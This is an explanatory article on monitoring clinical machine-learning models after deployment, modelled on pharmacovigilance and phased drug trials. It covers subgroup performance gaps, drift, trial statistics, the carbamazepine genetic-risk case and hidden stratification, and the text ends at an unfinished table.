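# Pharmacovigilance and Phased Clinical Trials as Models for Monitoring Medical Machine-Learning Systems After Deployment

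## Drugs, clinical models and why both can fail some patients

The World Health Organization defines pharmacovigilance as the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse effects of medicines. Most of this work happens after a medicine has gone on sale. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* explains that trials before approval enrol fairly few people, select them by set criteria and follow them briefly, so some side effects appear only when a mixed population, including people with other diseases, has taken the product for years. Since 2019 some researchers have proposed that hospitals monitor machine-learning systems in much the same way, because a system can be accurate on average and still do badly for some patients. The physician Peter Embi named this practice algorithmovigilance.

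Researchers test new drugs in four phases, and *Step 3*, a public guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the usual size of each. In Phase I, they give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients with the disease. These trials add safety data but are too small to show a benefit. In Phase III, researchers test for that benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. In Phase IV, after approval, they study several thousand more.

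Even a large Phase III trial, with 3,000 participants, has about a three-in-four chance of including no cases of an adverse effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. Trials also tend to leave out the youngest and oldest patients, people with several diseases and people taking other drugs (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*).

### What a clinical model does

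A clinical model is a machine-learning system whose output clinicians use to care for patients. It takes in data on one patient, such as an X-ray image or laboratory results, and returns an estimate, usually the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Someone must also choose a threshold, and the model flags patients whose estimates are at or above it, perhaps for a further test.

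Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434, a sensitivity of 0.95. It did not flag 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, a specificity of 0.64. This imbalance is deliberate, because a surgeon who adopts a 10% threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. A higher threshold would lower sensitivity and raise specificity without changing the model.

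AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91.

Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and actual outcomes. In an example from the FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, if a well-calibrated model gives a set of patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in every 100 of them have it. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, as ADNEX was in this group, where 23% more women had malignant tumours than the sum of its estimates. As Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, although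 no woman would then reach the threshold for the larger operation.

A high AUROC is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a clinic. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026), a comparison of general-purpose AI models on chest X-rays, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best at ranking patients but flagged very few of them.

### An invented chest X-ray model

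Suppose a hospital group runs a model on 100,000 chest X-rays a year, one per patient, and 2% of them show the condition the model is meant to detect. Its specificity is 0.95 for all patients. Its sensitivity is 0.86 for most patients and 0.65 for a 5% minority who have the condition just as often.

| In one year | Most patients | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
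| Patients with the condition | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cases flagged | 1,634 | 65 | 1,699 |
| Cases missed | 266 | 35 | 301 |
| Sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The overall figure is an average in which each group counts according to its share of the cases:

0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.8495

If the model were as sensitive for the minority as it is for the majority, it would miss 14 minority cases a year. It misses 35, which is 21 more. A hospital that tracks only overall sensitivity would see 0.85 instead of 0.86, and with 2,000 cases a year, chance alone can move that figure by more than this, about 0.015 either way. Even if the model missed every minority case, overall sensitivity would still be about 0.82.

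Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the model classifies correctly, is more or less useless for this purpose. The gap lowers it from 94.82% to 94.80%. (A model that flagged nobody at all would score 98%.)

### Why accuracy differs between groups

The invented gap of 0.21 is plausible. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models built with the best methods then available missed disease more often in under-served groups, across three large sets of chest X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found the same problem in a newer, expert-level chest X-ray model, which underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients, with larger gaps between groups than board-certified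 radiologists had.

*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026) reports one of the largest published gaps, for a model that detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays. Sensitivity was 0.32 lower in Asian than in White patients, and 0.46 lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74. But specificity was higher in the Asian and younger patients, and fewer of them had the condition. The researchers suggest that classification was more conservative in these groups. If so, part of the gap may come from applying one threshold to everyone, and a lower threshold for these groups could catch some missed cases but cause more false alarms. That explanation doesn't apply to the invented model. Its specificity is the same in both groups, so it separates sick patients from healthy ones less well in the minority.

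A model may do worse for some patients because its training data included too few of them. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a group that supplies one case in twenty has little effect on that total. Differences in equipment are another plausible cause. A model trained on one manufacturer's scanners may do worse on another's, so if a clinic with an old machine serves most of the minority patients, part of the apparent difference between patient groups comes from the scanners.

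Gaps are not inevitable, though. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found no notable differences between the AI and the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reported a similar result in a comparison that also covered makers of X-ray equipment. These findings are only partly reassuring, because 25 of the 29 subgroups in the second study's analysis had fewer than 300 women with cancer, too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

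### Why accuracy declines

Accuracy can also fall over time even if the software doesn't change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes by which part of the data has changed. Here, x is the information the model receives about a patient, and y is whether the patient has the condition.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in p(x), the mix of patients or inputs, while p(y | x), the chance of the condition given a certain input, stays the same. A hospital starts to serve an older district, or changes how it collects data.
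- **Concept drift** is a change in p(y | x) while the inputs look as they did before. New guidelines or new clinical practice can bring it about. So could a new disease that casts the same shadow on an X-ray as the old one.
- **A change in prevalence** alters p(y), how common the condition is, while patients who have it look as they always did. Their example is the seasonal rise and fall of flu.

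Covariate shift can lower the invented model's overall sensitivity even though the model handles each image as it did before. If the minority grows from 5% to 20% of patients and sensitivity within each group stays the same, overall sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.82. If only the prevalence of the condition changes, sensitivity and specificity hold, but the model becomes miscalibrated because its estimated probabilities still reflect the old prevalence.

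Each of these textbook cases holds one thing still while another changes, which rarely happens in hospitals. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that additional methods are needed to tell the mechanisms apart when they occur together. They also warn that average measures can hide a fall in performance within a subgroup, so the arithmetic of the X-ray example applies to later declines as well as to gaps that were there from the start.

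### Where the comparison with drugs came from

Embi was president of the Regenstrief Institute, a medical research organisation in Indianapolis, when he began to use the word. He later recalled, in a talk that the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation covered, that it came up at a 2019 meeting of health-system researchers in Portland, Oregon. Somebody had raised the question of how to deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning, and he answered that medicine would need something like pharmacovigilance for algorithms. By December of that year it was the title of a panel he moderated at a policy forum of the American Medical Informatics Association. According to the Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019), he defined it there as systematic monitoring of algorithms to "evaluate and respond to expected or unexpected health effects". (Some later accounts date the term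 to 2020, which is a year late.)

Drawing on the trial phases, he argued that even after Phase III tests on thousands of people, doctors miss adverse events unless somebody tracks them. He also said that an algorithm that works in one health system can't be assumed to work in another.

People now cite the definition of algorithmovigilance from Embí's 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, which covers the scientific methods and activities that serve the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care". This is wider than the 2019 version, which stopped at monitoring and response, and it follows the definition of pharmacovigilance almost term for term. The commentary responded to a study in which IBM scientists compared ways of removing bias from models that predict postpartum depression. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias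 from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) records that Embí already saw limits to the parallel, because algorithms vary in how hospitals deploy them, who works with them and where they enter the flow of care. Embí (2024), in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, presented the same definition to a US federal advisory committee. By late 2026, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* treated the term as established and extended it to user behaviour, complaints and patients' unintended exclusion from care.

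Balendran and colleagues turned the comparison into a list of five practices carried over from drug safety. They argue, in part, that drugs can be black boxes too. Doctors have prescribed some very common medicines for decades without a firm account of how they work, and drug safety researchers deal with this by studying what happens to patients.

| Practice | In drug safety | Their proposal for clinical models |
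|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies in larger and more varied populations; periodic safety reports | Tests on data from later dates, other institutions and other clinical settings; study of the effect on staff and workflow |
| Case reporting | Patients, clinicians and makers report suspected reactions | Anyone in contact with a model can report, with details of version, equipment and the events before the error |
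| Data standardisation | A shared dictionary of medical terms and a shared report format | Shared terms for data, devices and models |
| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug, or giving it again, to see whether the reaction goes or returns | Reproducing the error; testing the system's components separately |
| Dissemination | Prescribing information lists reactions by frequency and patient group | A document with each model that lists known failures and performance by subgroup, or admits that nobody has measured it |

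The article tests none of its five proposals on a working model, and some of the details need more thought. European prescribing information, for instance, sorts reactions into frequency bands, and "uncommon" means at least 1 in 1,000 but fewer than 1 in 100. The hypothetical X-ray model misses a case in 0.7% of images from the minority and 0.28% of images from everyone else. Both rates would be labelled "uncommon", which would hide the difference. Sensitivity by subgroup, which the article also recommends including in the document, would show it.

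### Where a model is unlike a drug

Embi himself says in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* (2026) that much of the analogy holds up and some of it does not. The most obvious problem is that a drug contains the same molecule in every hospital, and whether it works depends mainly on the patient. Balendran and colleagues observe that a model's results also depend on the local workflow, the surrounding computer systems and the conditions in which people use it. Drug safety monitoring relies heavily on pooling experience across many hospitals, but if a model's failures are local, a harm in one hospital may be a poor guide to the risk in another.

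A developer can also retrain a model that harms some patients and release a new version, whereas nobody can repair a drug's molecule. This is an advantage, but reports on the old version may not apply to the new one. The closest equivalent to a fixed substance is what the FDA glossary calls a locked model, which always gives the same output for the same input. Even when a model is locked, the patients and scanners can change.

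Software can log the input, output and time of every use, whereas people who study reports of drug reactions often don't know how many patients took the drug. The owners of the invented model could count their 100,000 images exactly, but they might not be able to find the harm. Automatic logs tend to lack the clinical context of an error, and adding it requires access to patients' health records, which raises privacy problems. A one-year log of the model's output would contain 93,401 unflagged images, 93,100 from people without the condition and 301 from people whose disease the model missed, and the owners could not tell the two groups apart from the log alone.

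## What drug trials show about subgroups before approval

Drug trials have roughly the opposite strengths to the X-ray model's log. They cover few patients, but researchers follow each one and record what happens. In most large trials, researchers also assign patients at random to get either the drug or a placebo or the usual treatment, so a difference in outcomes between the two groups is good evidence of what the drug does. Comparing outcomes only among women, or only among patients over 65, can show whether the drug affects them differently, as long as the trial includes enough of them.

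### What each phase decides

The purposes below follow *Phases of an investigation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An endpoint is the outcome researchers measure to judge the drug.

| Phase | Purpose | Typical endpoint | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Learn how the body handles the drug and which side effects come with higher doses | Side effects at each dose; drug levels in the blood | Whether to go on, and at what doses |
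| II | Look for an effect on one disease and for common short-term side effects | Something that changes quickly, such as tumour size | Whether a large trial is worth running, and how to design it |
| III | Weigh the benefits against the risks | Something that matters to patients, such as survival | Whether the developer applies for approval, and whether the regulator grants it |

By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, 33% from Phase II and 25% to 30% from Phase III, so 6 or 7 of every 100 that enter Phase I get past Phase III. In its guide, the agency advises developers to have adequate data from two large controlled trials before they apply. Some of these conventions may change, because the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (June 2026) sets out actions to speed up and modernise both early and late trials.

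All these decisions rest mainly on a drug's average effect across patients. Developers usually size a Phase III trial to detect the average benefit, and any findings about subgroups are a by-product.

### What the FDA requires

Since 1998 the FDA has required companies to present effectiveness and safety data by sex, age and race when they apply for approval. The current rule, in the eCFR, also covers other groups "when appropriate", such as patients with kidney failure. Companies must also report the number of trial participants by age, sex and race each year, so that a shortage in any group shows up early.

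FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998), the notice that introduced the rule, applies it only to data that a company already has. The rule sets no minimum number of patients from any group and does not oblige anyone to run another trial. It addressed the agency's finding that, in about half of cases, companies did not consistently check the data they had for differences between groups. An earlier government study had found that women took part mainly in the later phases of trials, which suggests that much of the early work on dosing used men.

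Most of the 13 comments on the proposal were favourable. Of the two that were not, one warned that the FDA was accepting "the real risk of false positives" to avoid a largely theoretical risk of missing something. The other called the proposal "relatively meaningless", because a company with no data on a group would have nothing to report. In response to concerns about statistics, the FDA said that companies need not routinely run formal tests but should look for differences large enough to matter in the clinic. It added that smaller differences would not ordinarily appear in the prescribing information.

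Since 2015 the agency has also published a Drug Trials Snapshot for each new drug, showing who took part in the key trials. FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* covers 46 drugs. The trials of brensocatib, a treatment for the lung disease bronchiectasis, had 1,977 participants. Half were 65 or older, but only 1%, or about 20 people, were Black. Zoliflodacin, for gonorrhoea, had 744 participants, of whom 55% were Black but only 9%, or about 67, were women. The underrepresented group therefore varies from drug to drug. The Snapshots also describe differences in benefits and side effects between groups, but FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots* warns that it isn't always possible to draw conclusions about them.

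### What it means when nobody is harmed

If none of the n patients in a group has a certain adverse event, the event's true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each patient has a probability p of having the event, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the group would have had at least one event more than 95% of the time.

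| Patients, none with the event | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3,000, a large Phase III trial | 1 in 1,000 |
| 150, a 5% subgroup of that trial | 1 in 50 |
| 67, as many as the women in the zoliflodacin trials | 1 in 22 |
| 20, as many as the Black patients in the brensocatib trials | 1 in 7 |

A trial can rule out a harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000 among its participants as a whole without ruling out a rate 20 times as high in a subgroup. To rule out the 1-in-1,000 rate in a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients, researchers would need 3,000 patients from that subgroup, or 60,000 in all if they enrolled each group in proportion to its size.

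Even these figures overstate what a trial can rule out. Only patients who take the drug count towards n, so if half the subgroup gets a placebo, n falls from 150 to 75 and the limit rises to 1 in 25. The rule also works only when no events occur. Some events, such as heart attacks, happen without the drug too, so researchers have to compare their rates in the two arms, which takes many more patients.

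### Testing whether an effect differs between groups

Researchers often test whether a drug works differently in men and women by testing it in each group separately. If the result is statistically significant in men but not in women, they may wrongly conclude that the drug works only in men. By the usual convention, a result is significant when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). Whether a group's result is significant depends on the size of the group as well as on the drug's effect.

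The correct method is a test for interaction, which compares the two effects directly. The difference between them is divided by its own standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move an estimate:

z = (effect in men − effect in women) / √(SE²men + SE²women)

A value of z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant. In an invented trial of a blood pressure drug, the results might look like this:

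| | Fall in blood pressure, compared with placebo | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Women | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Difference | 4 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

The trial gives almost no reason to think that the drug's effect differs between men and women, even though the drug "works" in men and "fails" in women. It doesn't prove that the effect is the same either, since the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 points in favour of men to 7 in favour of women.

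This mistake is easier to make when the groups differ in size. *Meta-Analysis of Age, Sex, and Race Disparities* reviews 17 trials of newer treatments for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. In each trial, 70% to 80% of the patients were men. Nine trials reported survival by sex. In five of them, men lived longer on the new drug and women did not, which the review counts as inferior outcomes for women. But if three-quarters of the patients are men, the standard error for women is about 1.7 times as large as for men. A drug with the same benefit for both sexes could easily give z = 2.5 in men and 1.4 in women.

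The review also pooled the patients who received the new drugs and found lower odds of survival in women (odds ratio 0.89). This is still not evidence of an interaction between sex and treatment, because women with this cancer may do worse on any treatment. Only a comparison with women in the control arms could show whether the drugs helped women less than men.

In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) compared the error rates of the two methods by simulating trials in which the drug had the same effect, if any, in both subgroups. The interaction test wrongly found a difference in the expected 5% of simulations. Testing each subgroup separately suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of them, depending on whether the drug had an effect overall. The usual false finding was a significant result in only one subgroup.

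### Why the correct test usually misses real differences

The interaction test has low power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a real difference. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points in one half of the patients and 5 in the other. The average effect and the interaction (the difference between the two halves) are both 10 points, but the interaction is much harder to detect.

Each subgroup has half the patients, so the variance of its estimate (the standard error squared) is twice that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one subgroup's effect from the other's adds the two variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Because variance shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, the trial needs four times as many to measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect. For an interaction a fifth as large as the main effect, it needs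 4 × 25, or 100, times as many. Brookes and colleagues got the same figures from simulations and add that smaller interactions are much more likely in practice than large ones.

Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) report in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 29% chance of detecting a subgroup interaction of the same size. Raising that chance to 80% would require a trial four times as large, which few developers run.

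Those numbers are for two equal groups, which is the best case. If a subgroup makes up a share q of the patients, the multiple is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 when q is one half and about 21 when q is 5%. A trial that needed 1,000 patients to show that a drug works would need about 21,000 to show that it works differently in a 5% minority, even if that difference were as large as the drug's overall effect. So except in the very largest trials, a finding of "no significant difference between subgroups" provides almost no information about small subgroups.

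### Searching many subgroups

Testing many subgroups can produce misleading results by chance, though low power might tempt researchers to do it. The classic example is ISIS-2, a trial in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, published in *The Lancet* in 1988. Within five weeks, 804 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, against 1,016 on placebo. But in an analysis by star sign, aspirin looked slightly harmful for patients born under Gemini or Libra, of whom 11.1% died on aspirin and 10.2% on placebo. Among everyone else, 9.0% died on aspirin and 12.1% on placebo.

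Nobody thinks that aspirin's effect depends on a patient's zodiac sign, and the investigators included the analysis to make that point. Fewer people notice that an interaction test would not have exposed the finding as spurious, since it gives a p-value of about 0.002 on these figures. That p-value does not account for how the signs were chosen. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and someone who sees the results first can pick the most striking pair.

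One remedy is to prespecify subgroups, which means naming them in the trial plan before anyone has seen the data. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 66 possible pairs, the threshold becomes 0.0008, and the star signs no longer meet it. False positives become likely with far fewer than 66 tests. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* cites ENOS, a stroke trial whose 15 interaction tests gave it a better than even chance of at least one false positive. The article mentions a rule of thumb of one or two subgroup analyses per trial, though it calls this perhaps extreme.

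Both remedies have drawbacks. A stricter threshold makes real differences even harder to detect, and a list that researchers fix in advance leaves out any group they didn't think of. The commenter who worried about false positives in the 1998 rule had a fair point, but false negatives were also a real risk.

### Harms that appear after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues counted how often serious safety problems emerge later, in a 2017 article in *JAMA*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. As Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports, 32% had at least one new safety event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. There were 123 events in all:

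- 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind in the prescribing information
- 59 safety communications from the FDA
- 3 withdrawals from the market

The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, and drugs with accelerated approval, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. (Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on early evidence that it will probably help.)

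*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a more recent count, found a higher rate, with safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings in the prescribing information, which Downing's team did not count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%).

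Both counts show that much remains undiscovered at approval and that finding it commonly takes years, but neither measures how many of the harms fell mainly on one subgroup.

### Diversity action plans

In December 2022, Congress tried to improve the trials themselves by passing the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which requires companies to send the FDA a diversity action plan for each Phase III or other pivotal trial. The plan must set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, according to RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the requirement applies to trials that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance.

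The FDA has not finalised that guidance. It issued a draft in June 2024 and took it down in 2025 after an executive order against diversity programmes, according to AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials*. The final version was due on 26 June 2025. DecenTrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (late August 2026) says that work restarted under a court order, that the FDA missed the deadline, and that a different document has in effect replaced the guidance. The FDA finalised that document, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials*, on 15 December 2025 (Miller and Yang, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Clinical Trial Participation*). It doesn't require diversity action plans, but King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* says it asks for enough women to detect clinically meaningful differences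 from men, and for the inclusion of under-represented racial and ethnic groups.

As of August 2026, the requirement was still law, but the event that would bring it into force had not happened. Companies had voluntarily submitted hundreds of plans in the meantime.

The law was meant to fix a large shortfall in representation. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* divides each group's share of trial participants by its share of patients, so a ratio of 1 is proportional. In trials behind accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, the ratio was 0.30 for Black patients, 0.31 for Hispanic patients and 0.64 for older adults.

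### Better enrolment or later surveillance

The FDA's 2024 draft treated diverse enrolment as essential to reliable data. The argument is that a trial can find a harm before the drug goes on sale, and that a control group makes the finding easier to trust. Balendran and colleagues put more weight on studies after approval because they reach more widely than trials do. Both approaches can be used, but money and effort are limited, and the two are good at finding different things.

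If a group makes up 5% of patients but only 1% of a 3,000-person trial, proportional enrolment would raise its numbers from 30 to 150. By the rule of three, the highest harm rate that could go unseen in the group would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50. That improvement is well worth having, but it would do very little to reveal a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If 100,000 people then took the drug, 5,000 of them from this group, the limit would fall to about 1 in 1,700, provided that someone recorded both the harm and the patient's group. But by then patients would already have been harmed, and without random assignment it is harder to tell whether the drug was the cause.

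This suggests that enrolment is better for detecting common harms and surveillance for rare ones. Neither detects modest differences in benefit well, at least until a great many patients have taken the drug. A cheaper, less discussed option is to study how different groups absorb and clear a drug, which FDA guidance has encouraged since 1993. A fairly small study of this kind can show that a group needs a different dose, because every participant supplies a useful measurement, whereas almost nobody does in a search for rare harms.

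Developers of clinical models can get subgroup data more easily than drug companies, which can't test a drug on past patients. If hospitals share stored X-rays from several thousand minority patients, a developer can run the model on those images without exposing any of the patients to a wrong result.

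## Choosing which groups of patients to watch

Before a developer can test a model on minority patients' X-rays, someone has to choose which minority groups to test. Groups are usually fixed in advance from facts that hospitals already record, such as age, sex, ethnicity, site and scanner, or combinations of them. Alternatively, an algorithm can search the model's results for sets of similar patients for whom the model performs badly. Fixed groups are easy to explain and count, but they help only if the relevant fact is recorded or closely correlated with something that is. In one well-documented drug-safety case, the relevant fact was not recorded.

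### Carbamazepine and an unrecorded gene

Carbamazepine is a cheap, effective drug for epilepsy, bipolar disorder and nerve pain. Rarely, it causes Stevens–Johnson syndrome or a more severe form, toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels off and more than 30% of patients die. *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine* (Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of these reactions at about 1 in 400 for Han Chinese patients and 1 in 20,000 for Europeans. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 1,200 Han Chinese patients on the drug, or 60,000 Europeans, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

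The explanation turned out to be genetic. Chung, Hung and Hong (2004), in *A marker for Stevens–Johnson syndrome*, compared Han Chinese patients who had developed the syndrome on carbamazepine with others who had taken the drug safely. All 44 patients with the syndrome carried HLA-B*15:02, a variant of an immune-system gene, but only 3 of the 101 without it did (Dean, 2015, *Carbamazepine Therapy and HLA Genotype*). Manufacturers agreed in December 2007 to recommend a blood test for the variant before patients with Asian ancestry started treatment, according to FDA's *Labeling to Recommend Genetic Test for Patients with Asian Ancestry*.

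Ancestry only roughly predicts who carries the variant. Dean reports that more than 15% of people in Hong Kong, Thailand and Malaysia carry it, compared with about 4% in northern China and under 1% in Japan and Korea. Even where it is common, most people don't have it. In a study of 4,855 Han Chinese patients that Galloway and colleagues describe, 7.7% were carriers, and doctors gave them other drugs. At the earlier overall rate of 0.23%, about 10 of the 4,120 patients who took carbamazepine would have been expected to have the reaction, but none did. If nearly all reactions occur in carriers, that rate corresponds to about 3% in carriers and almost zero in everyone else.

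Singapore's drug regulator began collecting DNA from patients with severe rashes in 2009. All 13 who had reacted to carbamazepine carried a particular gene variant, compared with 3 of 26 patients who had tolerated the drug. In 2013 the government made testing for the variant standard for new patients of Asian ancestry. Sung, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Usage Pattern of Carbamazepine and Associated Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions in Singapore*, counted 50 reported cases in the five years before the change and 4 in the five years after. New prescriptions fell by only 31%, so lower use can't explain most of the drop in cases. At least one of the four later patients was not a carrier, so the variant doesn't explain every case.

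The British guideline by Galloway and colleagues, published in April 2026, recommends testing every new patient regardless of ancestry, partly because people may not know or disclose it. The test should also cover HLA-A*31:01, a variant that raises the risk of skin reactions in Europeans and Japanese, among others.

Ancestry was still a useful clue. A regulator that compared rates by ethnicity would have seen the excess in Han Chinese patients, but would not have learned what caused it or that more than 90% of these patients were at little risk. Researchers found the variant by looking for what the patients harmed by the drug had in common.

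### Hidden stratification

Working backwards from a model's mistakes also exposed a well-known failure in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

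Hidden stratification means that a single diagnosis contains distinct sets of cases that nobody has recorded separately. People can look for these sets by reading through a model's errors, but they have to notice the pattern, and rare sets are easy to overlook. Specialists can also list the important types of case beforehand, although the list will omit any type they don't think of. When a radiologist made such a list for hip fractures, a model with an overall sensitivity of 0.98 turned out to have a sensitivity of 0.90 for subtle fractures.

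The researchers also tried automatic clustering, which sorts images by similarity without anyone specifying what to look for. It worked quite well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of images in a low-error cluster showed drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. On X-rays of limbs, it failed to separate the types of case the researchers already knew about.

### What records leave out

Better records would help hospitals choose which groups to watch. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of what companies disclose about FDA-approved AI devices. Companies gave information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of devices, on socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1% and on age subgroups for fewer than 19%. For most of these devices, a hospital can't look up how the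 model performed in even the obvious groups.

Even with complete records, the number of groups would be a problem, because each added characteristic multiplies it. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, ten sites and three makes of scanner give 1,200 combinations. The hypothetical X-ray model processes X-rays from 2,000 patients with the condition a year, which is fewer than two per combination on average.

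The recorded facts may also be the wrong ones for choosing groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on finding groups when patient data are missing, notes that the failures that matter in the clinic don't always correspond to the data developers have. According to Bissoto and colleagues, apparent differences between men and women in chest X-ray models often come from tubes and other devices visible in the image. The direction of the X-ray beam can matter more than the patient's sex, since a beam that enters from the front makes the heart look larger.

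### How subgroup discovery works

Subgroup discovery is the automatic search for such groups. Bissoto and colleagues tested it on 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a public collection with unusually detailed records. They used 178,684 images to train a model to detect an enlarged heart, 22,263 to find the groups and 22,281 to test them. Their procedure had five steps.

1. They ran each image through CLIP, a general-purpose model that links pictures with text. This turned the image into a list of numbers (its features) that describe its appearance, which they then shortened.
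2. They added the heart model's own prediction for that image.
3. They used a clustering method called a Gaussian mixture model to sort the images into 15 groups.
4. They measured the heart model's performance in each group and compared it with performance on all the other test images.
5. They looked for recorded attributes that were much more or less common in the group than outside it. A difference of 65% against 50% was about the smallest that counted.

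The clustering in step 3 works by probability. For an image with features z and prediction ŷ, the probability that it belongs to group j is proportional to

P(group j) × P(z | group j) × P(ŷ | group j)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the prediction influences the groups, which depend only on appearance when γ = 0. When γ = 10, the prediction has ten times its ordinary weight on a logarithmic scale.

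A hospital could sort new patients into groups as they arrive, because steps 1 to 3, unlike step 4, don't require knowing which patients really have an enlarged heart.

Oakden-Rayner's team took the features from the model they were testing instead of a separate one. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that training pushes a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, so its features may carry little or no trace of a poorly taken image, even when the fault affects the network's accuracy. A separate model partly avoids this, but the groups then depend on which model researchers choose. None of the 15 groups had a link to lung disease when the features came from CLIP, but four did when they came from BiomedCLIP, a version trained on medical material.

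### What Bissoto and colleagues found

The heart model's overall sensitivity was 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across 17 recorded groups and from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 discovered groups. The table lists some groups of each kind.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
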